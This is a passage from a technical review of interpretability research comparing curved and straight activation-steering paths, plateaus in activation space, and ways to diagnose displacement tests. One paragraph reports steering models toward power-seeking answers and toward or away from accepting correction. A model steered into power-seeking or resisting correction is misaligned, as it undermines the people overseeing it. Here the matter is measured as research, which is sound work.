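The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Distance along a curve is a sum of small steps, so it grows with the number of values between the two ends. If the centroids for 91 ages were scattered at random and a spline joined them in order of age, the distance along the spline from 20 to 60 would still be about four times the distance from 20 to 30. If the outputs were also fairly evenly spaced, the correlation would be close to 1 for distances along the spline and almost zero for straight-line distances. The low correlation for straight-line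 distances is more informative, because it rules out centroids evenly spaced along a straight line. For weekdays, it also suggests a shape less regular than a flat circle, on which straight-line distances would have a correlation of about 0.98 with distances around the edge.

### Jumps along the straight path

To test the points between the centroids, Wurgaft and colleagues steered the activation to 50 points along each path, for up to 50 pairs of values in each task, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. On the curved path, the probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in turn. On the straight path, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, which the researchers call teleportation. Near the middle of some straight paths, words unrelated to the task became more likely than any single answer.

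To measure how far the outputs strayed from natural ones, they compared each output distribution p with the nearest distribution q on the output curve:

departure = −log Σ √(pᵢ qᵢ)

The sum inside the logarithm measures overlap and equals 1 when the distributions are identical. Each total is the sum of the departures at all 50 points. The last two columns show these totals converted into a typical overlap at each point.

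| Task | Total departure, curved | Total departure, straight | Typical overlap, curved | Typical overlap, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The ratio of straight to curved is between 2.6 and 3.0 in every task, but the difference in overlap is much larger for ages than for weekdays. The measure also doesn't capture progress, because it uses the nearest natural output. An intervention that left the model answering "Monday" throughout would have a departure near zero.

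The comparison has a flaw. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the entire activation at each point on the straight path, but on the curved path they replaced only the 64 dimensions in which they had fitted the curve and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. The endpoints of the two paths were therefore not strictly identical, and some of the difference in outputs may come from replacing different amounts of the activation.

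Oozeer and colleagues repeated the four tasks, restricting both paths to the same 64 dimensions, and the difference in departure nearly disappeared. On their scale, the straight path's departure was slightly higher than the curved path's on weekdays (0.1014 against 0.1011) and letters (0.0261 against 0.0232). The straight path did slightly better on months (0.1116 against 0.1152) and ages (0.1882 against 0.2076). The weekday result is not very informative because neither method moved the model much. A weekday was the most likely next word at only 4 to 5% of the points.

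For ages the interventions did work, and the target was the most likely answer at the end of every path. The curved path passed through 95% of the ages in between. Its outputs changed by a total Hellinger distance of 8.1, compared with 0.54 on the straight path. Oozeer and colleagues interpret the longer distance as overshooting. But two ages picked at random from the 91 are about 30 years apart, and outputs that pass through 30 ages in turn have to change a great deal. The evidence that a curved path visits the values in order therefore seems sturdier than the evidence that its outputs are more natural. (Both studies steered in layer 28, and Gupta and colleagues found that weekday outputs change in steps when the steering takes place in an early layer.)

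### From outputs back to activations

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose 20 distributions along the output curve, for instance from Thursday to Sunday, and searched for a path through activation space that would make the model produce them. The search started from the straight line between the centroids and could move every point on it, including the ends. It did not reward paths for staying close to the activation curve.

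The recovered paths bent towards that curve anyway. On a score where 1 means a path lies exactly on the activation curve, they scored 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.42, 0.32, 0.23 and 0.24 for the straight lines.

This is better evidence against the straight path than the distance correlations, because the search could have stayed near the straight line if that had produced the right outputs. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary from Goodfire, the company behind the study, points out that the geometry of the activations and the geometry of the outputs did not have to agree at all. But some agreement is unsurprising so late in the network, where only about three layers remain to turn the activation into an output. The score for ages also leaves about half of the recovered path's variation unexplained.

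A further experiment used a small network trained to predict video frames of a car in a valley. Its activations for different car positions lie on a curve that folds back, so the activations for the far wall and the goal are close together. When Wurgaft and colleagues steered the activations along the curve between two positions, the predicted frames showed the car climbing the hill. When they steered in a straight line, the frames showed a blurred car that then jumped to its destination. The correlation between distances was 0.99 along the curve and 0.06 along straight lines, but the 0.99 means little because the researchers calculated the "output" distribution over positions from each activation's distance to the centroids, so the two curves were bound to match. The predicted frames are more convincing because they come from the network itself.

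They also extended the method to surfaces. They assigned unrelated words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama 3.1 8B a long list of the words visited on a random walk across the grid. The model's activations came to form a curved sheet with the same layout as the grid. Steering along the sheet in one direction moved the predicted position across the grid without moving it up or down, while steering along straight paths again produced jumps.

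### A change of mean that also changes the spread

On the weekday circle, the straight path fails by producing the wrong day or no day. A straight path can also reach the intended value but change something else. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of integers sampled from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution, so the researchers could read the model's belief about the mean and spread directly from its output.

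They varied the mean from 300 to 700 with a standard deviation of 100, and then varied the standard deviation from 20 to 200 with a mean of 500. Each set of activations formed a smooth, strongly curved line. A set of linear probes, one for each mean, identified the mean correctly 87% of the time in the first layer and 99% in the last. But a probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 became less accurate on pairs of means further along the curve. Linear probes can evidently be accurate even when no single direction works along the whole curve.

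The next test was to move the model from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500, using the centroids for 300 and 700. Going halfway along the straight line between them brought the mean to 500 but made the distribution much too wide. Following the curve also raised the mean and kept the spread close to 100.

The quantity itself does not force the representation to curve. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the logarithm of the probability of x is

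−x²/(2σ²) + μx/σ² + a term that does not depend on x

If σ is fixed, only the middle term changes the shape, and it is proportional to μ. The distributions therefore lie along a straight line in log-probability, and the one halfway between means of 300 and 700 has a mean of 500 and the original spread. If the model's logits followed this formula exactly and depended linearly on the activation, the straight path would have kept the spread constant. The distribution widened, so at least one of these conditions fails.

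The model also produces wide distributions without intervention. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the input from a mean of 300 to 700 partway through, the model's mean adjusted quickly, but its spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. The straight path may therefore pass through states that resemble ordinary uncertainty. It is still a flawed intervention because it changes the spread when the experimenter wanted to change only the mean.

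Mean and spread also interact in the activations. Sarfati and colleagues tried to predict the centroid for any combination of the two by adding the displacement along the mean curve to the displacement along the spread curve, but the predictions missed the true centroids. A displacement for a change of mean, measured at one spread, may therefore be wrong at another, even from the same starting mean. Curved methods also had limits. When they steered using a curve through the probes' directions instead of the centroids, the spread stayed correct only for means between about 300 and 500.

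### Varying the curvature directly

Training determines the curvature of a language model's representations, so Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, built artificial data with adjustable curvature. They placed two groups of points on separate patches of a sphere, embedded the sphere in 512 dimensions and tried to move points from one group to the other. The sphere's radius was 10/κ, where the curvature κ ranged from 0.1 to 20.

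The curved method uses *kernel principal component analysis*. It represents each activation by its coordinates and their products, takes a straight step in that larger space, and converts the result back into an activation. The conversion turns the straight step into a curved one.

Linear and curved steering performed about equally well when the curvature κ was below 2. When κ was above about 8, linear steering pushed points far from the data, while the curved method stayed stable. Across all curvatures and steering strengths, the curved method got at least as close to the target group as linear steering in 72.9% of conditions.

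This fits the geometry, since a step of length 1 along the tangent to a sphere of radius 100 ends only 0.005 from the surface, while the same step on a sphere of radius 0.5 ends 0.62 away. Raval and colleagues used the same range of steering strengths throughout, so raising the curvature also lengthened the steps relative to the radius, by a factor of 200 from the lowest curvature to the highest. Much of the failure of linear steering may therefore be overshooting. The curved method also had a built-in advantage, because it rebuilt each steered point as a weighted average of the original data points, which kept it near them whatever the step size.

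The results on language models were mixed. On multiple-choice questions about power-seeking, curved steering raised the probability of the power-seeking answer by 47 percentage points in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, compared with 16 for linear steering. For corrigibility, meaning acceptance of human correction, curved steering gained 17 points in Llama against 21 for linear steering, but 93 against 2 in Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. Linear steering did better in both models for humorous writing. These scores measure how strongly each method can push the model, and the two methods do not share endpoints as Wurgaft and colleagues' paths do, so a higher score for curved steering is weak evidence that the behaviour lies on a curve.

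### The quantity was known beforehand

The clearest of these comparisons started from a quantity that the model was already known to represent. Wurgaft and colleagues measured activations at the position where the model was about to answer, and sorted them by that answer. Sarfati and colleagues could read the mean and spread from the model's predictions. For weekdays, Engels and colleagues had already shown by patching that the circle encodes the day of the week. Because the models were known to represent these quantities, the jumps and widened distributions are evidence that the straight path was wrong.

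Better results from a curved path than from a straight one would not be evidence that a researcher had picked the right quantity. Suppose a researcher believes that a model represents the typical temperature of each month in Paris, but it represents only each month's position in the calendar. The months get steadily warmer from January to July, so sorting their centroids by temperature puts them in calendar order. A spline through these centroids would follow part of the circle of months. Steering along it would produce smooth, ordered outputs and work better than steering along the straight path, even though the temperature theory is false.

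## Separate states arranged in a circle: when a partial shift does little

A spline fitted through the weekday centroids only interpolates between them. The stretch between Monday and Tuesday might represent Monday evening, uncertainty about which of the two days it is, or nothing.

Whether a model represents time continuously or as separate days matters when a theory predicts a partial shift. If the model tracked time continuously around the circle, "late on Monday" should move the activation part of the way towards Tuesday. If it has seven separate states, the activation may stay where it was. If an experimenter then moves the activation partway towards Tuesday, the output may still fit an ordinary Monday. Either result could wrongly persuade a researcher that the model doesn't represent the day.

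### Activation plateaus

Language models often barely respond to a small change in an activation, then respond abruptly to a slightly larger one. A region where small changes barely affect later layers is called an *activation plateau*, and small changes at its boundary have large effects. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, took activations from real text in an early layer of GPT-2 small and turned them towards random directions. The output hardly changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. Randomly generated activations showed no such plateau.

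In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved the activation at the last word, after the first layer, in a straight line from one prompt's value to another's. They measured how far the activation after the last layer moved. For pairs like "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", this distance stayed nearly flat, jumped around the middle and levelled off. For two prompts that differed only in ending with "a cloud of mist" or "a cloud of dust", it grew almost steadily. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and later in training, and untrained networks had none. Janiak and colleagues mention Gemma as an exception, although later work measured plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

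Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, traced the effect through GPT-2 Large. Each layer made the plateaus slightly flatter and the boundary sharper, so the number of layers between the intervention and the measurement mattered most. Holding the output of the attention blocks constant hardly changed the curves, but doing the same to the MLP blocks, which process each position's activation separately, removed the plateaus.

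### The right direction, 40% of the way

In a toy network, t is the fraction of the way from Monday's activation to Tuesday's, and the output completes this share of its change:

1 / (1 + e^(−20(t − 0.5)))

| Part of the step taken | Change that a straight-line theory predicts | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.03% |
| 25% | 25% | 0.7% |
| 40% | 40% | 12% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
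| 60% | 60% | 88% |
| 75% | 75% | 99% |

Every displacement in the table points exactly from Monday to Tuesday and has the intended length in the layer where the experimenter makes it. A researcher who uses only 10% pushes would still see almost no effect, and would see almost none from a random vector either. Starting at 40% and adding 20% of a step, however, would produce three-quarters of the whole change. If the activations in a late layer follow the same curve, a 40% step in an early layer produces a late displacement with the right direction but less than a third of the predicted length.

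Averaging across prompts can hide these jumps. If the boundary lies 20% of the way along the shift for some prompts, 80% for others, and is spread between those points for the rest, the average response rises gradually even though the response to each prompt jumps.

Steering between languages is a real case in which length matters. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) subtracted the centroid for English text from the centroid for Chinese text in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 and added the difference to activations from English Wikipedia. The model's next token was Chinese 59% of the time. Choosing a better length, the same for every activation, raised this to 68%. Adjusting the length separately for each activation, so that it landed at the least sensitive point in the Chinese direction, raised it to 69%. On web text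 not used for tuning, the individual adjustment helped more, raising the rate from 75% to 78%. Overshooting and undershooting evidently cause some failures, but one well-chosen length avoids most of them. Some activations, mainly in the middle of a word, never produced a Chinese token at any length.

### Seven minima around the week

Gupta and colleagues looked for plateaus on the weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. They wrote 20 sentence templates, such as "On Monday, she missed her train", and filled each with all seven days. In layer 2, they moved the activation at the day's name around a fitted curve in equal steps and measured the effect at the final full stop. They avoided questions about weekdays because a prompt whose answer must be a day might itself cause discrete behaviour in the model. The seven day names received 74% of the next-word probability in the arithmetic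 questions that Wurgaft and colleagues used, compared with 2% in the new sentences.

The output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. This contrast grew from layer to layer, so it didn't arise only in the final conversion to words.

Gupta and colleagues also measured sensitivity at each point with the *Jacobian*, a matrix that gives the change in each number of the layer-28 activation for a tiny change in each number of the layer-2 activation. In Llama, the Jacobian's overall size had seven minima, one at each day. The low regions extended inwards and outwards from the curve, like the spokes of a wheel. The table gives the ratio of the sensitivity between days to the sensitivity at the days.

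| Direction of the tiny change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the curve | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction off the circle | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The minima in overall sensitivity are shallow, and GPT-2 XL hardly has them, partly because the overall figure combines thousands of directions, most of them unrelated to weekdays. Only the first row matters for a partial shift from one day to the next. If sensitivity rises and falls smoothly between the two extremes, the first quarter of the way from Monday to Tuesday produces about 16% of the total change in Llama, 13% in Mistral and 23% in GPT-2 XL. These steps are much gentler than those in the toy network. A researcher would still measure an effect, but it would be well below the prediction.

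The names of the days amplify the pattern but don't fully explain it. Moving around the circle strongly changes the logits for "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on, even when their probabilities are tiny. When Gupta and colleagues removed 14 weekday tokens from the output and recalculated the probabilities, the effect became much smaller, but seven peaks remained. Random sets of other tokens showed the same periodic pattern, and the tokens that followed it most closely were unrelated to weekdays.

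### Steps in layer 2, a smooth change in layer 28

When Gupta and colleagues steered in layer 28 instead, the output changed much more smoothly. Wurgaft and colleagues also reported smooth steering from that layer, and both results fit the finding that plateaus sharpen as more layers follow the intervention. A gradual change in the output after steering late in the network is therefore weak evidence that the model has states between the days. It may show only that the last few layers can turn a mixture of two activations into a mixture of two answers.

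The comparison on arithmetic questions changes the position as well as the layer. Gupta and colleagues steered the activation at the day's name in layer 2 and at the answer's position in layer 28. For "two days after Monday", the first activation represents Monday and the second represents Wednesday. Some of the difference in smoothness may come from this change in position.

Steering at a badly chosen layer can have no effect. On these questions, steering at the day's name produced the intended answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14, but never by layer 22. Steering at the answer position never worked before layer 18 but succeeded 83% of the time by layer 31. If a correct displacement were tested only at the day's name in layer 22, it would fail, and the theory behind it would wrongly appear false.

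Some tests along the curve could not detect separate states. In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) steered models to random points on a weekday spline, including points between the days, and scored the text partly on whether it mentioned days and how varied those days were. A point that later layers turned into an ordinary Monday or Tuesday would score as well as a meaningful state in between.

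### What low sensitivity indicates

Gupta and colleagues treat low sensitivity as a sign that an activation resembles those the model produces naturally. The evidence for this is mixed. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations built from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary vectors lack the plateaus that surround natural ones. But Finlayson and colleagues found that sensitivity at a single point does not distinguish natural activations from artificial ones with similar statistics.

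Finlayson and colleagues did find a difference between natural and artificial activations when they tested pairs. Sensitivity rose to a barrier between two natural activations, while artificial pairs generally shared one region of low sensitivity. In every model, natural pairs had the higher barrier at least 94% of the time. The peaks between weekdays are therefore better evidence for separate states than the minima at the days. However, Finlayson and colleagues, who include Wurgaft, expect a more complicated picture for very similar activations, such as those for one word in slightly different contexts, which may still lie on a continuous curve or surface.

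Researchers have also not settled what causes plateaus. Heimersheim and Mendel suggested that error correction produces them. A model that stores more concepts than it has dimensions will pick up faint traces of unrelated concepts, and its later layers have to suppress them. Heimersheim also acknowledged that the result might only show that GPT-2 behaves oddly on activations it never normally produces.

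If later layers correct errors, a push along a genuine concept should leave the plateau sooner than a push along a blend of two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this in six models with directions for concepts such as wealth and gender. They fitted an exponent that equals 2 if pure directions have no advantage over blends, and found about 2.3. For two concepts with equally strong effects, this means an even blend has to go about 5% further than either concept alone to leave the plateau. This advantage for pure directions appeared in all six models, while random directions gave an exponent of about 2. However, a 5% difference would be easy to miss in a single steering experiment.

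Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that these doubts limit what their sensitivity map can show. They also tested only one concept, which has just seven possible values, and this may make separate states especially likely. They suggest repeating the work with a concept that varies continuously, such as colour.

### Late on Monday

The best evidence for a continuous circle came from Engels and colleagues. They had noticed that the activations for plain weekdays cluster at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. To test whether other phrases would produce activations between the clusters, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and plotted the layer-30 activations in the plane of the weekday circle. The early version of each day lay closer to the day before, and the late version lay closer to the day after. "Morning" and "evening" had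 a similar effect. Engels and colleagues only plotted these activations, so the experiment does not show whether the model uses the shift.

Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift in Llama with 22 clock times, in sentences of the form "It was 9 p.m. on Monday". The activations moved in the expected direction, but by 6.3 degrees at most, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the angle increased steadily with time and each day's centroid corresponded to noon, 11 p.m. should lie about 24 degrees past the centroid. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty", produced shifts of about the same size, so the small shifts may not represent the time of day at all.

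They tested this by steering the model on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", which made it predict an hour. They combined the probabilities of 625 ways of writing a time into one average. If the circle works as a clock, moving the day's activation halfway to its neighbour should change this average by about 12 hours. It changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute.

The model represented the hour in a different direction. Gupta and colleagues took the average difference between activations for late and early times and removed the part that ran along the circle. Adding what remained moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on the sign. They made this push the same length as the push along the circle, so the push along the circle did not fail merely because it was short. A random push of the same length changed the predicted hour by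 less than 0.03.

In this case, the partial shift failed because the network represented clock time mostly outside the weekday plane, not within it as the theory predicted. The main direction for clock time was at 88 degrees to the plane, so a displacement test restricted to the plane would have missed nearly all of the clock-time signal.

### Undecided between two days

Positions between days could also represent uncertainty. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying the stated frequencies from "always" one day to "always" the other. They used every pair of days in both orders and read the layer-28 activation at the final full stop.

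As the balance between the two days became more even, the activations moved inwards along one day's spoke instead of around the circle. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the circle's radius, while the angle to the nearest spoke hardly changed. Five other ways of expressing doubt, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern. For neighbouring days, the two groups of activations were too close together to separate cleanly.

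Suppose a theory predicts that an even choice between Monday and Wednesday moves the activation from "always Monday" halfway to "always Wednesday". Suppose the activation instead moves inwards along Monday's spoke, by 30% of the predicted distance. Its displacement has a cosine of 0.78 with the predicted one, but this partial match is misleading because the activation is no closer in angle to Wednesday than when it started.

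Averaging across prompts makes the problem worse. If half of the undecided prompts stay at Monday's angle and half move to Wednesday's, their average lies at Tuesday's angle, 0.27 of a radius from the centre. A researcher who worked only with centroids would find a weak representation of Tuesday, although none of the prompts mentioned that day. Gupta and colleagues avoided this by analysing the two groups separately.

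### Measuring displacements within one context

The final check for states between the days used ordinary text. In Gupta and colleagues' web excerpts, activations scatter around each day by 0.65 of the circle's radius, enough to reach well into the gaps between days. But most of this scatter comes from context shifting all seven days together. Without that shared shift, the scatter is only 0.23 of the radius, and the activations form seven separate clusters.

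This result applies to displacement tests in general. Subtracting the activations of two excerpts cancels their shared shift when the excerpts differ only in their last word, but if the excerpts are unrelated, the difference still contains both contexts.

A displacement between unrelated excerpts has a typical error of 0.92 of a radius, which is longer than the average step of 0.90 between neighbouring days. Within matched excerpts, the error is about 0.35. If the scatter is normal and equal in all directions within the plane, single displacements have an average cosine with the true step of 0.70 for unrelated excerpts and 0.96 for matched ones. The same network, tested on the same step, would therefore look like a mediocre match or an excellent one depending on which excerpts are compared.

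Averaging many unmatched displacements reduces random error, but it can't remove a consistent difference in context. If Sundays appear mostly in church notices and Thursdays in company statements, the displacement from the Thursday centroid to the Sunday centroid also includes the difference between company statements and church notices.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built their concept directions from at least 30 matched pairs, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". As a control, they averaged 30 differences between randomly paired activations from web text. These differences reflect ordinary variation between contexts but share no concept. This is a stricter control for a proposed displacement than random vectors, which seldom resemble the difference between two real activations.

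## Telling a wrong theory from a wrong geometric assumption

Suppose a researcher compares measured displacements with a predicted direction and gets a mean cosine of 0.56. This is far above chance but nowhere near a match. At least four quite different situations produce this score:

- The network places the days of the week on a circle, the data cover the four steps from Monday to Friday, and the predicted direction is the average of those steps.
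- The network places numbers on a helix that advances by 1 per unit, has a radius of 3.7 and turns once every ten units. The researcher tests steps of five, which move the activation 5 along the axis and 7.4 across it.
- The values lie evenly along a straight line, but every displacement also contains random scatter 1.48 times as long as the true step.
- The values lie evenly along a straight line with no scatter, but the predicted direction is 56 degrees off.

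In the circle, helix and scatter examples, the theory about the quantity is correct. In the last example, the theory may be wrong because the predicted direction belongs to another quantity, or it may be correct and the researcher estimated v from unsuitable prompts. All four examples have the same score but different residuals.

### What the residuals look like

On the circle, the part of the residual at right angles to the prediction changes with the starting day. It is −0.85R for the step from Monday, −0.38R from Tuesday, 0.38R from Wednesday and 0.85R from Thursday. On the helix, the residual of a five-unit step is always 7.4 long, but it turns by 36 degrees each time the starting number goes up by one. The residual is zero for steps of ten.

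When the scatter is random, residuals differ even between two prompts about the same pair of values. Averaging 100 displacements for each pair cuts the scatter to a tenth and raises the cosine to 0.99. In the other three examples, averaging changes nothing.

When the predicted direction v is wrong by a constant angle, all steps of the same size leave the same residual, and doubling the step doubles the residual. This can happen only if v comes from somewhere other than the average of the displacements under test, such as another data set. Recomputing v from those displacements raises the cosine to 1.

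Coding by size would never have produced a score of 0.56, because the cosine is 1 and only the lengths are wrong.

| Situation | Cosine with v | As the starting value changes | As the step grows | After averaging many prompts per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Differs from pair to pair | Residuals turn in order | Displacement returns to zero after a full turn | No change |
| Helix | Depends on step size | Residuals turn in order and repeat every period | Residuals vanish at multiples of the period | No change |
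| Straight line with scatter | Differs from prompt to prompt | Residuals have no order | Cosine rises steadily | Residuals shrink |
| Wrong direction | Same for every pair | Residuals stay the same | Residuals grow in proportion | No change |
| Coding by size | 1 | Residuals lie along v, and their length depends on the value or the position | Direction stays right | No change |
| Wrong variable | Close to 1 or −1 | Displacements form two opposite groups | Both groups lengthen | Groups cancel if mixed |

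Testing only one or two step sizes can be misleading, because a larger step can raise the cosine in two of these cases. In the scatter example, a step five times as large gives a cosine of 0.96. On the helix, doubling the step from five to ten raises the cosine to 1, but a step of fifteen lowers it to 0.90.

### Checking the direction on a second sample

The first and easiest check is whether a second sample gives the same v. *Split-half agreement* is the cosine between two vectors estimated from separate halves of the data. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) applies it to sentiment directions in English, Hausa and Yoruba, using pairs of pleased and annoyed messages about the same topic. The study keeps each topic within one half because shared topics would inflate the agreement. It also compares split-half agreement with probe accuracy,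 which measures how well a probe can read sentiment but not whether the method keeps finding the same vector.

Each half contains only half the data, so the vector from the full sample is more reliable than the agreement suggests. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), a study of how irrelevant context changes models' answers, uses a standard correction for this:

reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

Here r is the agreement between halves. For directions with random errors, the square root of the reliability estimates the cosine between the full-sample vector and the true one. If the halves agree at 0.5, the reliability is 0.67 and the full-sample vector has a cosine of about 0.82 with the true one, so even a perfect theory tested on noiseless displacements could score no higher than 0.82. For errors in v alone to explain a score of 0.56, the halves would have to agree at only about 0.19.

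Other stability checks reuse data, which inflates their results. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) resampled its data 200 times and counted a direction as stable if the resampled versions had an average cosine above 0.8 with the original. Early layers scored 0.74 to 0.80, and later layers scored higher. But for a difference of means, resampling pure noise would give about 0.71, because each resample draws on the same data as the original. The study's directions come from probes, so the comparison is rough, but 0.8 seems like a low threshold. Braun's comparison of 150 pairs with 500 also reused data, since the larger set included the smaller one. Pure noise would give 0.55 in that case, so the cosines above 0.95 for most data sets are still strong evidence of stability.

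A direction can also be stable but hard to tell from its neighbours. *From Stories to Features* (2026) built vectors for 1,036 concepts from two halves of 500 stories for each side of the contrast. In all three models, the distance from every concept to its nearest neighbour was still more than 2.4 times the estimated noise.

Agreement between samples rules out noise in v, but it doesn't show whether the representation is straight or curved. The average of the four steps from Monday to Friday would be just as reproducible if the days lay on a curve as if they lay on a straight line.

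### Contexts and unreliable steering

The direction should also stay similar across contexts. For each of 36 data sets about a model's behaviour, Braun's thesis compared vectors from seven kinds of prompt, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples or a filled-in answer. Cosines between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. A score of 0.56 is well within this range, so a researcher could get the "wrong direction" pattern just by estimating v from one kind of prompt and testing it on another.

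The seven kinds of vector pointed in different directions but steered about equally well on average, and they mostly succeeded and failed on the same data sets. With every kind, roughly a third of prompts moved the wrong way, though the share ranged from 3% to 50% across individual data sets. Braun takes this as a further sign that the model often represents these behaviours nonlinearly.

The data can't establish this. Each data set has only two values, an answer that fits the behaviour and one that doesn't, and two points always lie on a straight line. Without intermediate values, there is no sequence along which the residuals could turn. Braun also compared the lengths of the individual displacements with the length of their average, and found higher ratios in the data sets where steering worked badly. But when all displacements have the same length, this ratio is 1 divided by the mean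 cosine, and it would be about 1.8 in both the circle and the scatter example.

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain unreliable steering without assuming curved representations. They assume that each concept has a fixed straight direction, but that these directions overlap because a model has more concepts than dimensions. For each prompt, an ideal displacement leads from the current activation to one that expresses the concept. A steering vector usually deviates from this ideal, and the deviation contains components of other concepts, which may help or hinder the intended one. Two vectors at the same angle to the ideal can therefore have different effects. Gao and colleagues prove that the displacement can be used to estimate the size of the deviation but not to predict whether it will help.

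They report evidence for this structure across 100 concepts and several models. When displacements are scattered, the residuals should vary with the value of the quantity if the representation lies on a curve, but with whatever else is in the prompt if concepts overlap. Researchers can distinguish the two cases using a data set with many values and matched contexts, but not one with only two values.

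### Reading the quantity better than shuffled labels allow

If the direction is unstable or the match is poor, the next step is to check whether the activations contain the quantity at all. The obvious method is to train a probe, but a probe can succeed even when the quantity is absent. In the least steerable data sets in Braun's thesis, the two kinds of answer overlapped along v, but a different linear classifier separated them completely. Braun tested that classifier on the same 1,000 activations used to train it. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, however they are labeled.

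Testing on new data avoids this problem, and shuffling the labels gives a chance baseline. Kumar and colleagues shuffled the labels 1,000 times and kept only directions along which the centroids varied more with the real labels than in 99% of the shuffles. In their arithmetic study, 89% of 1,620 combinations of model, task, layer and quantity were readable by this standard.

A successful probe is weak evidence for a theory about one particular quantity, because the probe may be reading a related one. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the product 3 × 7 = 21 determines both the last digit of the answer and the carry of 2, so a probe for either can succeed by reading that product. Between 78% and 91% of pairs of quantities had directions closer together than chance would explain.

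A failure to read the quantity is also ambiguous, because the network may not represent it or may represent it at a different layer or position. Ordinary linear and nonlinear probes almost completely failed on the onion representations, even though the networks could repeat the sequences.

Steering can fail even when the quantity is readable. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) distinguishes three cases using two measurements at each layer. The first is the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step directly to an intermediate activation and checks whether the right word ranks first. The second does the same after a small trained network corrects the activation. If both fail, Billa treats the concept as absent and expects no method to steer it. If only the corrected version succeeds, the information is there, but steering with a difference of means won't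 work. If the logit lens succeeds, simple steering should work.

The best logit-lens accuracy for a concept predicted how well steering worked. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, its rank correlation with the largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. For continents, the accuracy reached 0.70, and steering raised the probability of the target answer by 77 percentage points in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Accuracy stayed below 0.05 for concepts related to odd and even numbers, and steering had little effect on them.

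Billa describes the intermediate case as nonlinear encoding, but the measurements don't fully support this. The logit lens tests only the model's own linear read-out. A concept could lie on a straight line that doesn't yet point towards the right output words, and the correction network could then succeed with little more than a rotation. With a trained linear correction, the first success came two to five layers earlier, though this didn't close the gap.

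The choice of layer matters either way. In the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, the corrected version recovered over 70% of answers in five kinds of task, while the logit lens recovered none and steering had no effect.

### Plotting the residuals

Once the quantity is readable, the researcher can sort the residuals by value, starting point and step size. Plotting the residuals along the two directions in which they vary most will often show the pattern, but it is more objective to compute the cosine between pairs of residuals and check how it changes with the distance between their starting values. For five-unit steps on the example helix, the cosine is 0.81 when the starting values are one apart, −1 when they are five apart and 1 when they are ten apart. If the residuals were random scatter, the cosine would be about 0 at every distance, and if they came from a constant error in direction, it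 would always be 1.

Telling the two errors apart depends mostly on the design of the data. Detecting a turn requires at least three values, and distinguishing a circle from an arc requires values on both sides of the point where the cycle restarts. Step sizes should include some that are multiples of a suspected period and some that aren't. The researcher should also group the residuals by variables the theory leaves out, such as the prompt format or the answer the model was going to give. If one of these variables separates the residuals cleanly, the theory probably uses the wrong variable.

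### Scoring rival shapes

Residual plots suggest a shape but don't measure how much better it fits than the alternatives. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for scoring several shapes on the same activations. Each shape is a rule for how far apart any two values should be, such as the difference between them for a line or the length of the chord between them for a circle. The method then looks for a linear map W from the full activation to three dimensions that makes the distances between the mapped activations match the rule as closely as possible.

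The score comes from activations that the fit did not use:

stress = Σ (|W xᵢ − W xⱼ| − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are two activations and dᵢⱼ is the distance the shape requires. A stress of 0 means that every distance matches.

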